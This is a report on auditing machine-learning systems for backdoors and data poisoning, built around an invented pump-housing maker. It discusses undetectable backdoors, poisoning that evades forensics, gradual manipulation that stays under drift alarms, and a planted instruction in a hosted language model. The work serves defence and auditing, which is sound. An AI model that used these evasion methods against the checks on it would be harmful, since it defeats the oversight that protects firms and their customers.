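A firm doesn't need to find a backdoor if it can make any possible backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the successor to the undetectability paper, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest approach is to train the model further on clean data. One TrojAI method first retrains the model on random labels until it has forgotten its task, and then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct examples. The hope is that the backdoor doesn't come back. To measure how well such methods work, TrojAI used a score called fidelity:

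$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

If the trigger worked every time before treatment and 20% of the time afterwards, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the fidelity would be about 0.76.

In the image round, a simple method that deletes some weights scored 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A method that corrects the model's internal values as it runs scored above 0.9, but its developers had trained it on many models with known backdoors. Language models were harder, and the best entry on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52, with the triggers still working 66% of the time on average. Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

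The theory also gives reason for caution about further training. The 2022 paper shows that a malicious trainer can prepare any neural network so that the usual training method doesn't change it. A firm that fine-tuned such a network would probably become suspicious when the network learned nothing new, but a subtler version might escape notice.

Another approach changes how the firm uses the model rather than the model itself. In randomised smoothing, the firm adds random noise to many copies of a photograph and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the photograph by much less than the noise does, the triggered and original photographs will get nearly the same answer. The 2022 paper proves this and explains the method's weakness, which is that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger. For the invented firm, enough noise to mask a trigger might also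 hide a hairline crack.

An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for every picture close to a chosen one, so that averaging over nearby pictures gives the wrong answer too. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 paper by asking the model about inputs that look like random, ordinary ones. They illustrate the principle with a program that adds numbers but is wrong for 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate:

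$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

The random number cancels out, and the program never receives the original question. All three steps are right together about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right about 99% of the time. An attacker who had rigged the answer to one sum would gain nothing, because the user never enters that sum directly.

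The method needs only query access, and it works even against undetectable backdoors. But it depends on a known mathematical relationship between the right answers to different questions. The 2024 paper proves results for cases where the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Its only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the client can check.

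Different assumptions can lead to a less hopeful result. In the 2024 paper, the attacker picks the input to corrupt but does not choose the correct answers. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied the reverse that same year: the attacker chooses the true rule, and the input is drawn at random. They found that defence was possible in some cases and impossible in others.

The method could suit the invented firm's delivery forecasts if delivery time grows roughly in proportion to order size. The firm could calculate the forecast for a suspicious order from the model's forecasts for several ordinary ones, so a trigger in the suspicious order would have no effect. But if the relationship is that simple, the firm could just as well fit its own model. The method would be most valuable for the camera, but nobody knows of a comparable rule that links the right answer for one photograph to the right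 answers for others.

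## How long an audit finding stays valid

The hypothetical pump-housing maker replaces its forecasting model every week, so a test result from Monday may describe a model that is no longer in use the following Monday. In a 2021 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues ask when and how often to evaluate a model that keeps learning. The answer depends on whether the auditor's conclusion concerns one version of the model or the process that produces each version.

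### One version or the whole process

A finding about a version identifies the model by its hash. For example, the auditor might report that the camera model approved on 3 March caught 288 of 300 cracked test housings. This result remains true of that file, although it becomes less useful as the housings change. It doesn't apply to the model that replaces the file in April.

A finding about the process covers every version produced during the audited period. The auditor might conclude that, from January to December, the firm trained each forecasting model on approved data, tested it on the same past orders, and had a second person approve it before use. This also gives some confidence in next week's model, as long as the process stays the same. But the evidence is indirect, because a firm can follow every step and still produce a model with a backdoor.

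Suppose the firm's staff skipped the approval in 3 of the year's 52 retrainings. An auditor who checked 10 retrainings at random would miss all three about 52% of the time. Approval records are quick to read, so the auditor should check all 52. Slower tests, such as repeating a training run, are practical for only a few versions, and the auditor should choose them without warning the firm. The audit report should give the hashes of the tested versions, the period that the process finding covers, and the changes that would invalidate that finding.

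### Drift and gradual manipulation

Drift from a worn tool or a fading lamp is often gradual, and someone who wants to manipulate a model can imitate it by changing the data a little at a time.

Drift-detection software offers limited protection against attackers. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains that most drift detectors are designed for changes in the data that are unrelated to the model in use. An attacker, however, chooses changes to get past that model, and may also manipulate the drift detector.

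An attacker can also exploit a genuine change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes false records that slow a model's adaptation to a real change by contradicting it, even when the false pattern is much smaller than the real one. For example, a foundry that had become slower after losing staff could falsely report a few on-time deliveries, and the forecasting model would take longer to adjust to the delays.

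The drifting numbers alone can't show the cause. The auditor needs evidence from outside the data stream:

| Further evidence | Suggests natural drift | Suggests manipulation or a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same castings with a separate gauge | The gauge confirms the change | The gauge shows no change |
| Replace the worn tool or lamp | The readings return to normal | The shift continues |
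| Compare the foundries | Most shift together, as in icy weather | One shifts alone, with no physical reason |
| Read the maintenance and access logs | A work order matches the date | Somebody changed a setting without a work order |
| See where the shift ends | It ends when the physical cause does | It ends just below the alarm limit |

To find out why the camera system's scores have changed, the firm can keep some old housings and their original photographs. If the current model scores the original photographs differently than before, the model has changed. If those scores are the same but new photographs of the old housings score differently, the camera or lighting has changed. If neither set of scores has changed, the new castings must be different.

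Comparing the foundries resembles a rule in *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for checking model training that is spread over many computers. When the method flags more than half of the computers working on the same stage, it treats the change as natural and training continues. This is reasonable if the parties are independent, since most are unlikely to start cheating at the same time. At the invented firm, though, someone with access to the delivery database could shift every foundry's figures at once, and an honest foundry's figures could shift alone because it bought a new furnace. The comparison is therefore better for deciding what to check first than for clearing or accusing anyone.

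### A shift of 0.2 standard errors a week

Suppose a foundry reports the number of days between each order and its dispatch. The weekly average has been 10 days, with a standard error of half a day, which is how much the average typically varies by chance. The foundry now lowers the reported average by 0.1 days, or 0.2 standard errors, every week. The firm's alarm sounds when the average is 3 standard errors from the figure the firm compares it with.

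Ignoring noise, the gap after $t$ weeks, in standard errors, is:

$$\text{from the previous week: } 0.2t - 0.2(t-1) = 0.2, \qquad \text{from a fixed reference: } 0.2t$$

The gap from the previous week never reaches 3, but the gap from the fixed reference does after 15 weeks, when the foundry is reporting 8.5 days. Without the fixed reference, the foundry could be reporting 4.8 days after a year and still not have set off the alarm.

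Comparing each week with a recent average doesn't help much, because the average moves too. When a week is compared with the average of the previous four, the gap is only 0.5 standard errors. The firm would have to average the previous 29 weeks for the gap to reach 3 standard errors.

Noise changes when the alarms sound. If it follows a bell curve and the firm knows the reference value exactly, the fixed comparison has about a 94% chance of sounding at least once within the 15 weeks, and more than a 50% chance by week 11. The comparison with the previous week would also sound occasionally, because both of its figures are noisy. With the limit still at 3 standard errors of one weekly average, it would sound in 3.6% of weeks during the manipulation and 3.4% of weeks without it, so an alarm would be almost worthless as evidence of manipulation.

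A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, raises an alarm sooner. It subtracts a small allowance from each weekly gap from the fixed reference and adds up the results, so a run of small gaps can eventually trigger an alarm. With the common settings of 0.5 for the allowance and 5 for the alarm limit, it would do so in week 10, again ignoring noise.

A foundry that knew the simple alarm's threshold could stop shifting the average at 2.9 standard errors and keep an advantage of nearly a day and a half, though noise would probably trigger the alarm before long. The fixed reference therefore limits how far the foundry can move the average, whereas the weekly comparison limits only the speed.

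The drawback is that genuine changes also set off the alarm. If the foundry opened a second moulding line and cut its time to 8 days, the new average would be 4 standard errors from the reference. The alarm would sound in about 84% of weeks until somebody changed the reference, whereas an alarm based on comparison with the previous week would probably sound once and then stop.

Staff will be tempted to reset the reference just to silence the alarm. If the foundry is cheating, a reset gives it another 15 weeks. The firm should reset the reference only when independent evidence supports it, such as the carrier's own collection times, and should record who approved the change and why. It should also keep each old reference so that an auditor can see how far the figures have moved over several resets.

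### Controls on retraining

A firm can apply the same principle to models by keeping a frozen reference set. It sets aside verified examples, stores their hash, and tests every new version on them. It should compare the results with those of the audited version as well as last week's. If the only rule were that each weekly version may be at most half a percentage point worse than the one before, performance could fall by 26 points in a year.

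Frozen examples also become outdated. A set from January contains no housings of a design the firm introduced in June. The firm can add a second, dated set for the new design and keep the first one unchanged.

Somebody who did not prepare the data should approve each retraining. That person needs to see how many records each supplier added, what changed in the code, and how the new model performed on the frozen set. Weekly approvals can become a formality. CISA recommends continuously updating models with new operational data, but Zanotti's experiments on retail sales suggest that a firm with stable demand might lose little accuracy by retraining less often. If the invented firm retrained monthly, it could examine 12 updates carefully instead of hurrying through 52. Retraining too rarely is also a risk. Berghoff and colleagues describe a dilemma between plasticity (taking in new information)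 and stability (keeping old knowledge that is still relevant).

Before a new camera model takes over, the firm can run it alongside the old one, which still controls the gate. If the two disagree about 40 of 10,000 housings, an inspector can cut open all 40. Both can still be wrong when they agree, because they may have learned from the same false labels. Also running the audited version reduces this risk. For weekly forecasts there is no time for a long trial, but the firm can test the new model on past orders whose outcomes it has verified.

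If a new model is bad, the firm needs one from before the problem began. In the foundry example, where the alarm took 15 weeks to sound, the last 12 weekly models would all be too recent. The firm should therefore keep the audited version, along with its training data, settings and software, for as long as the audit finding matters. It must also remove the false reports from the archive, or the model will learn the same errors from them at the next retraining.

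Logs have to last long enough for an investigation. A cracked housing may fail years after it passes the camera inspection, so the invented firm should keep the camera's logs and training archives for as long as the housings are in use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. For a language model, this includes the complete text the model received for one answer, which systems rarely store. An unannounced update by the vendor can also make an earlier answer impossible to reproduce, so the firm should save each input and output of the model that reads suppliers' offers, along with the time and the vendor's stated version.

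Some events should prompt a new audit before the next scheduled one:

- The firm changes its integrator, base model, training code or data sources.
- The model gets a new use, or gains control over a machine or an order.
- Somebody bypasses an approval, or the live model doesn't match the approved hash.
- An alarm against a fixed reference is still unexplained after two weeks.
- The model makes a harmful decision that has no ordinary explanation.

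The new audit can be narrow. For instance, if the firm adds one foundry's delivery reports, the auditor can examine that source and the first model trained on it, and rely on the earlier findings for the rest.

### Tracing a bad decision back to training records

When a cracked housing fails in a customer's pump, investigators can use the logs to find the photograph, the score and the model version. Influence functions are one way to then find the training records responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which rules out harmless records until only suspect ones remain.

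The method first groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters. It then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group and checks whether the model still gives the wrong answer. With $x_a$ for the photograph, $y_a$ for the wrong label, $F$ for the original model and $F^-$ for the model without the group, the group counts as innocent if:

$$\ell\big(F^-(x_a), y_a\big) \le \ell\big(F(x_a), y_a\big)$$

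The error $\ell$ is small when the model confidently gives the wrong label. In one test it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after removing an innocent group of records, and 6.91 after removing a poisoned one. The method discards the innocent groups, divides the remaining records into new groups, and repeats the test until it finds no more innocent groups.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 mistakes in each of nine experiments with images and malware. Their method found between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned records, and at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for CIFAR-10. On a larger image collection, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

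Methods designed for screening were unreliable in this role. Spectral signatures, one such method, detected 92.4% of the poisoned records when the trigger was a coloured square. When the trigger was a real pair of glasses in photographs of faces, it detected 67.4%, and more than half of the records it flagged were not poisoned.

These results come from experiments run under favourable conditions. The investigator has the model and all its training data, and starts from mistakes that poisoning is known to have caused. In the test with the glasses, 10% of the training photographs were poisoned, compared with perhaps 0.05% at the invented firm. The method also isn't designed for an attacker who edits the model's parameters directly. Most of a camera's mistakes are ordinary ones, so the investigator has to consider that explanation before suspecting an attack.

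The firm may care more about who supplied the bad records than about which records they were. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, score contributors directly. During training, the system saves copies of the model at several points, called checkpoints. For each training record $z$ and mistaken input $\hat z$, it later calculates:

$$I(z, \hat z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z),\; \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \hat z)\big)$$

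Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $t$, and $\eta_t$ for the size of the training steps there. The cosine is close to 1 when training on $z$ pushes the parameters in the direction that makes the mistake more likely. A contributor's score is the average of their highest-scoring records, typically 32 of them, because averaging all the records would hide a contributor who had poisoned only one in a thousand.

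Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten contributors, made one to four of them malicious, and compared their method with an older one that unlearns each contributor's whole dataset. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that each method identified. The researchers set the thresholds so that ordinary mistakes by clean models would rarely lead to an accusation.

| Attack | *UTrace*, one malicious | *UTrace*, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
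|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| False labels on one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew, with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

The second row is closest to the case of a bribed labeller who marks one foundry's cracks as "sound". Both methods usually found a single culprit but missed most of a group of four. Unlearning often misses groups because removing one culprit's records leaves the others' in the model, just as one copy of the false delivery record hid the other in the regression example.

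A contributor's rank can still be useful when the score is too low for an accusation. In the Witches' Brew tests, the contributor with the highest *UTrace* score was malicious every time, even when the method produced no accusations. The firm could start by re-inspecting that contributor's records, but it should not end a contract because of the score. Rose and colleagues note that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent contributor.

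The right method also depends on the kind of model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) hid a trigger in 5% of the examples used to fine-tune a language model. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar, but a method that also used the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

A firm has to prepare for tracing before anything goes wrong. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses training in which contributors keep their data and send only updates to a shared model. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) observes that methods for this setting typically assume that somebody stored the gradients during training, and that they can't work for code-writing models whose developers kept none. The invented firm could require its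 integrator to save checkpoints, and its labelling contractor to record who labelled each image so that a successful trace could identify the labellers as well as the photographs.

A firm that uses a hosted model can't trace a fault to the training data on its own. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial assistant that starts recommending a fraudulent product. The firm can examine logs, prompts and stored documents, and might find a planted instruction, but only the model's provider can check for poisoned training data. An outside investigator who sees only questions and answers can draw no more than a low-confidence conclusion about the cause.

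### Change plans for medical devices

Makers of medical devices also want to retrain models after an outside examiner has approved them. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let makers skip that submission for changes that follow a plan the FDA authorised in advance. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

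In the December 2024 version of its guidance, FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each with acceptance criteria that the maker sets beforehand. The plan should cover data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers define the range within which the software may change itself.

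A plan for the invented firm's forecasting model might allow monthly retraining on reports from the existing foundries, as long as the code and the types of input stayed the same. A new model could replace the old one only if its average error on 500 verified deliveries was no more than 5% above that of the audited version. Adding a foundry, or accepting a model that had failed the test, would fall outside the plan and require a new review.

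The authorisation works much like a finding about a process. FDA does not intend to review again whether each change made under the plan was adequate, but it expects a summary of those changes in the maker's next submission for the device. FDA also guards against gradual change. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. An updated version can serve as the new reference only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The invented firm could copy this by letting only an outside auditor change its reference.

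Medical device plans have legal force that a factory's own plan lacks. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. A pump manufacturer could get some of the same effect by writing the plan into its purchase contract and requiring notice of every departure.

The plans also have a different main purpose, which is to keep a device safe and effective as its maker improves it. A model with a well-hidden backdoor could still meet every performance criterion. For a factory, the plan would need further conditions, such as a limit on how many records one supplier can add between reviews.

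## Which audit methods carry over from other sectors

The FDA's change plans are one of several methods that a factory could borrow. Cloud customers, plant operators, car makers and banks also depend on systems that somebody else built, and they have developed ways to check them. The argument for applying those methods to machine learning has four premises:

1. Auditors can check the system against written criteria.
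2. If the required controls work, the bad outcome is unlikely.
3. If the bad outcome has happened anyway, the auditor can recognise it.
4. One audit can serve many customers, which keeps the cost bearable.

Each of the four conditions is largely true in at least one of these sectors. If all four were true of learned systems, auditors could apply the existing methods with little change. At the fictional pump-housing maker, however, each is true of only some parts of the machine-learning systems.

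### Criteria that auditors can check: cloud services

The invented firm can't enter the data centre where its hosted language model processes suppliers' offers. Firms that rent storage or computing power have the same problem, and in Germany many of them rely on BSI's C5 catalogue. BSI first published the catalogue in 2016, according to its *Criteria catalogue C5*. The procedure for checking the criteria came from accountancy. An early edition, BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, already specified ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the auditing standard.

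Under ISAE 3000, the auditor first decides whether to accept the job. *ISAE (UK) 3000* (Financial Reporting Council, 2020), which adopts the international text for Britain, requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The report's readers must have access to those criteria, and the auditor must expect to be able to get the necessary evidence. If one of these conditions is missing and nobody can fix it, the auditor must turn the job down as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires them to take it.

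The provider then describes its service and controls and declares that the controls meet the criteria. Schellman, an audit firm, examines whether the description is fair and carries out the usual Type 1 or Type 2 assessment of the controls. If a criterion in a Type 2 audit requires the provider to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor could take the personnel department's list of everyone who left that year, draw a sample, and compare each leaving date with the date the account closed. An auditor who checked only the current settings couldn't tell that an account had stayed open for three weeks in March.

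Two auditors would probably agree on such a finding, so this method works well for cloud services. The current edition, C5:2026, has 168 criteria, up from 121 (cloudmagazin, 2026), and treats supply-chain security as a separate topic. Some buyers already require an attestation. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* mentions that Germany's digital healthcare system requires a Type 2 report.

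#### AIC4, the extension to machine learning

BSI extended C5 to machine learning with a second catalogue, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4). Criterion OIS-06 in C5 requires the provider to manage its risks systematically, and SR-02 in AIC4 builds on this by requiring it to consider AI-specific attacks as well. DM-02, also in AIC4, covers access to the training and input data. A customer usually needs audit reports on both catalogues, and BSI recommends asking for new ones regularly, for example every year.

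SR-02 turns a worry about AI into a criterion that an auditor can check. The auditor can confirm that the vendor of the offer reader listed poisoning among its risks, chose safeguards and documented its reasons. The auditor can do this without knowing whether somebody has poisoned the model, because SR-02 concerns what the vendor did about the risk. A criterion about the model itself, such as "The model contains no backdoor", would be far more useful to the invented firm, but nobody knows how to check it.

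BSI describes the extent to which auditors can examine robustness and explainability as an open question. An audit report doesn't by itself show that a service is robust enough for a particular use, so the customer has to make that judgement and bear any remaining risk. The customer also has to spot any weaknesses in the report, because BSI doesn't choose the auditors or review their reports.

AIC4 is voluntary, and there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets it. Its criteria focus on techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks, which cover most of what the invented firm uses. But BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly.

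#### The A5 draft

In July 2026, BSI published a community draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and accepted comments until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a German security consultancy, the draft is for everyone along the AI value chain, including providers and operators. The audit procedure follows C5 and is therefore based on ISAE 3000.

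If the invented firm's inspection camera runs on the factory floor and isn't part of a cloud service, AIC4 does not cover it, but A5 could. A5's first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any technology and any use. A module this general can hardly specify how to test a camera with castings from each foundry, so the firm would have to add that criterion itself, or BSI would have to write a more specific module.

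### Controls that make failure unlikely: factory control systems

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. A firm that applies them divides its plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and identifies the conduits, which are the connections that carry data between zones. At the invented firm, the camera and its reject gate might form one zone and the office computers another, and the integrator's remote connection would be a conduit.

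The firm then sets a target security level for each zone, based on the attacker that the zone should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Example at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody hostile, only accidents and carelessness | An operator plugs a laptop into the wrong socket |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and few resources | A dismissed employee tries an old password |
| 3 | A skilled attacker who knows control systems and has moderate resources | A criminal gang that specialises in factories |
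| 4 | A skilled and highly motivated attacker with extensive resources | A foreign intelligence service |

The technical requirements get stricter with each level and fall into seven groups, including identifying users, limiting what they can do, protecting the system's integrity and restricting the flow of data. The auditor compares the level a zone has achieved with its target. If the camera zone needs level 3 and its operators still share one password, the auditor records the gap as a finding.

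Other parts of the series deal with suppliers. Part 2-4 covers firms that install and maintain control systems, including how they handle accounts and remote access. Part 4-1 covers how manufacturers develop products, from analysing threats to handling reported flaws, and part 4-2 covers what the finished components must be able to do. The invented firm could write part 2-4 into its contract with the integrator, and parts 4-1 and 4-2 into its contract for the sealed camera. The auditor would then have criteria for checking both suppliers and would not have to rely mostly on their assurances.

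All this suits attackers who have to break in or exceed their permissions. The invented labelling contractor's staff don't have to do either. A bribed labeller who marks cracked housings as "sound" uses a valid account for its intended purpose, and needs none of the skills in the table. Let $b$ be the yearly chance that an outsider breaks in and corrupts the training data, and $a$ the chance that an authorised party supplies false data. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is:

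$$1 - (1-b)(1-a)$$

With invented values of 20% for $b$ and 3% for $a$, this comes to about 22%. Controls that cut $b$ to 1% would reduce the total to about 4%, which would be worth the money. But even perfect protection against break-ins would leave the 3%, and the real value of $a$ is unknown.

Checks on incoming data can miss wrong labels. IEC 62443 requires systems to validate inputs that affect the industrial process. This is easy for a temperature sensor, because a reading of 900°C from a tank of cooling water must be wrong. But a photograph of a cracked housing labelled "sound" can pass, because its format, size and label are all permitted.

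Zones can still help with poisoning if the auditor considers how the system learns when drawing them. Anyone who can write to the archive of old photographs can influence the reject gate after the next retraining, so the archive's target should be at least as high as the camera's. An ordinary assessment would treat the archive as office storage and might give it a target of level 1 or 2. A separate zone for the trusted test housings and their records would help keep the training and test labels under different people's control, and the conduits are a good place to enforce the limit on each supplier's records.

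### Failures that auditors can recognise: banks

Cloud and factory audits concentrate on a program's surroundings, but banks examine the model itself because a wrong formula for pricing loans can lose money even on a secure computer. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, described three elements of model validation: assessing whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Supervisors revise such guidance, so an auditor who takes criteria from it should cite the edition in force.

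The guidance relied on "effective challenge", which means that the people who question a model need enough independence to criticise it, enough knowledge to find its faults, and enough influence to get it changed. A bank should also validate the models it buys. If the vendor won't disclose the formula, the bank can ask for test results and compare the model's output with the bank's own experience. The invented firm could likewise ask its integrator for test results.

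Back-testing, which compares predictions with results, can work very well, and it lets a validator see that something is wrong without understanding the cause. A bank might forecast a daily loss that its trading should exceed on only 1% of days. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the forecast on two or three of 250 trading days. Under a scheme that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 1996, supervisors accept up to four such days and presume that a model with ten or more is faulty. If these days occur independently, an accurate model will have five or more in about 11% of years, but ten or more in only about one year in 4,000.

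An auditor can back-test the invented firm's forecasts in the same way, because the castings arrive within weeks. The auditor has to check the forecasts against the arrival times in the goods-in log. Otherwise, if the firm used a foundry's false dates both to train the model and to judge its forecasts, the forecasts would look excellent.

Back-testing is much harder for the camera. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The firm has the opposite problem, because it can cut open the housings the camera rejects, but the ones that pass go to customers. It therefore has to rely on pressure tests of some of the passed housings, and those tests won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared.

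#### The German catalogue for AI in finance

BSI has written a test catalogue for AI in finance. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) announced it in August 2025, together with a catalogue for public administration. According to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine, the finance catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, and each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods and possible tools. iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* adds that an initial questionnaire adapts the audit to the system, and that firms can use the catalogue for self-assessment as well as external audits.

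d-fine suggests that other sectors could use it as a guide. Its fairness criteria would matter little for pump housings. The pairing of criteria with test methods is worth copying, though, because it quickly exposes an empty requirement. If the invented firm wrote "The training data must be free of manipulation" and then had to name a test beside it, the best it could offer would be a sample or a screening test that misses some of the manipulated records.

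#### A trial audit of a traffic-sign reader

BSI has also tested criteria adapted from the car industry. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) describes a project that derived 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, partly from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. The project tested several of them on a model that recognises German traffic signs and classifies more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly.

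One requirement, a limit on the model's worst-case error, was too vague to audit, so the project restated it as more than 90% accuracy under specified conditions. The model correctly classified 2,031 of 2,580 pictures (78.7%) in simulated heavy rain and 552 (21.4%) when a standard attack algorithm altered the pictures. It failed both tests, and a different auditor with the same pictures would have reached the same verdict.

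The model passed a requirement that the training, test and evaluation data be independent. The evidence was source code that split the data into three sets with no pictures in common. This is a sound check against one common mistake, but it would not detect a poisoned dataset, which could be split in the same way.

The trial suggests that whether auditors can recognise a failure depends on who supplies the input that causes it. The auditors could produce rain and altered pictures themselves and watch the model fail, but only the attacker knows which input triggers a backdoor.

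An auditor can estimate how many false labels a firm's checks catch by planting known ones. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together and share what they learn. At the invented firm, testers could put 50 false labels into a copy of the image archive, let the staff run their usual checks, and then go through the results with them. If the checks found 40, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The firm would then have a rate measured on its own data instead of a public dataset, though it would apply only to the kind of false label the testers had planted.

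### One audit for many customers: car makers

Car makers send confidential drawings and prototypes to thousands of suppliers. If every car maker audited every supplier, both sides would spend a great deal of time on audits. For example, if a supplier had 12 customers and each sent two auditors for two days each year, the audits would take 48 auditor-days a year and cover nearly the same questions 12 times.

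TISAX, which the ENX Association runs for the car industry, replaces separate audits by each customer with one assessment. The supplier registers the sites and kinds of information to be covered, and assesses itself against a questionnaire from the German automotive association, VDA. An audit firm approved by ENX then checks the answers. Where customers need a high level of protection, the auditor usually reviews documents and interviews staff remotely. For a very high level, the auditor visits the site. A successful supplier receives labels valid for up to three years and decides which customers can see them on ENX's online platform.

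Cloud providers share audits on an even larger scale. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers download its C5 report from a self-service portal, according to its *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*. Customers still need to check what a report covers. The C5 report for the company's new European Sovereign Cloud covers only the design of the controls, so it isn't evidence that they worked for a year.

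A shared audit is useful as long as customers need to know the same thing. Most car makers want to know whether a supplier can keep their drawings secret, so one audit can serve them all. The invented firm's customers would have different questions about its camera. One might want to know how many cracks it misses in a large housing for a high-pressure pump. Another might buy only a small housing, which the camera has inspected for just a month, and want to know how many cracks it misses there. A TISAX label would answer neither question, because it mainly covers how well a supplier protects information. The label could also remain valid through 156 versions of a model that the firm retrains every week.

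A cloud provider's attestation doesn't show whether the customer has configured the service securely, as cloudmagazin points out. With machine-learning systems, the customer is often responsible for more of the system. The vendor of a vision model may have an excellent audit report, but a customer may then fine-tune the model on images that the vendor's auditor never saw.

Sharing audit results works better for models than for suppliers in one respect. Two factories of the same company can have quite different practices, whereas all copies of a downloaded model with the same hash are identical, so a thorough audit of one copy would apply to everyone who uses the model unchanged. The auditor's mistakes would also affect all of these users. If the auditor missed a backdoor, a thousand factories might rely on the report and skip their own tests.

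The labelling contractor is a good candidate for a shared audit with a private supplement. An auditor could examine its accounts, approvals and staff rules once for all its customers. Each customer's own inspectors would then relabel a sample of that customer's images, because a shared report can't show whether the contractor labelled that customer's hairline cracks correctly. A small contractor may be unable to pay for the shared audit. Similarly, heise online notes that C5 is expensive enough to favour established providers.

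### How far the sceptics and the builders disagree

BSI says that standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to AI because AI systems have a specialised structure, and that auditors first need suitable criteria, methods and tools. In 2023, von Twickel judged that the methods and tools either did not exist or were not yet practical enough.

Three years later, Gekker and colleagues take much the same view in a July 2026 research agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. They list training-data poisoning among the risks that "do not fit existing audit procedures". The field hasn't agreed on what to test and lacks reliable tools for many attacks, and some assessments will need technical breakthroughs. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits, and they disclose that it could profit from the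 recommendations. The poisoning experiments and the proof of undetectable backdoors are independent evidence for the technical claim.

Others are building on existing audit methods. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, criticised draft rules for auditing critical infrastructure because they hardly mentioned recognised audit standards. It listed several proven ones, including ISAE 3000 and ISO's audit guidelines. Its comment wasn't about AI, but A5 takes the same approach. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it, November 2026) reports that the TÜV organisations, Germany's big inspection and certification companies, are moving AI certification into regular operation. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is a draft framework for designing schemes that assess whether AI systems meet requirements.

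BSI denies that standards transfer directly, but it also bases A5 on an accounting standard. These positions are compatible because the rules for conducting an audit carry over, including those on independence, evidence, sampling and reporting, while the technical criteria and tests for a model often don't. Bitkom similarly distinguishes the procedure of an audit from the security measures it examines. Gekker and colleagues accept that some adaptation is straightforward, such as extending penetration tests to the computers that run AI. Work on the missing tests has also begun. *DIN SPEC 92006*, published in February 2026, sets out requirements for the tools that auditors use to test AI (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026).

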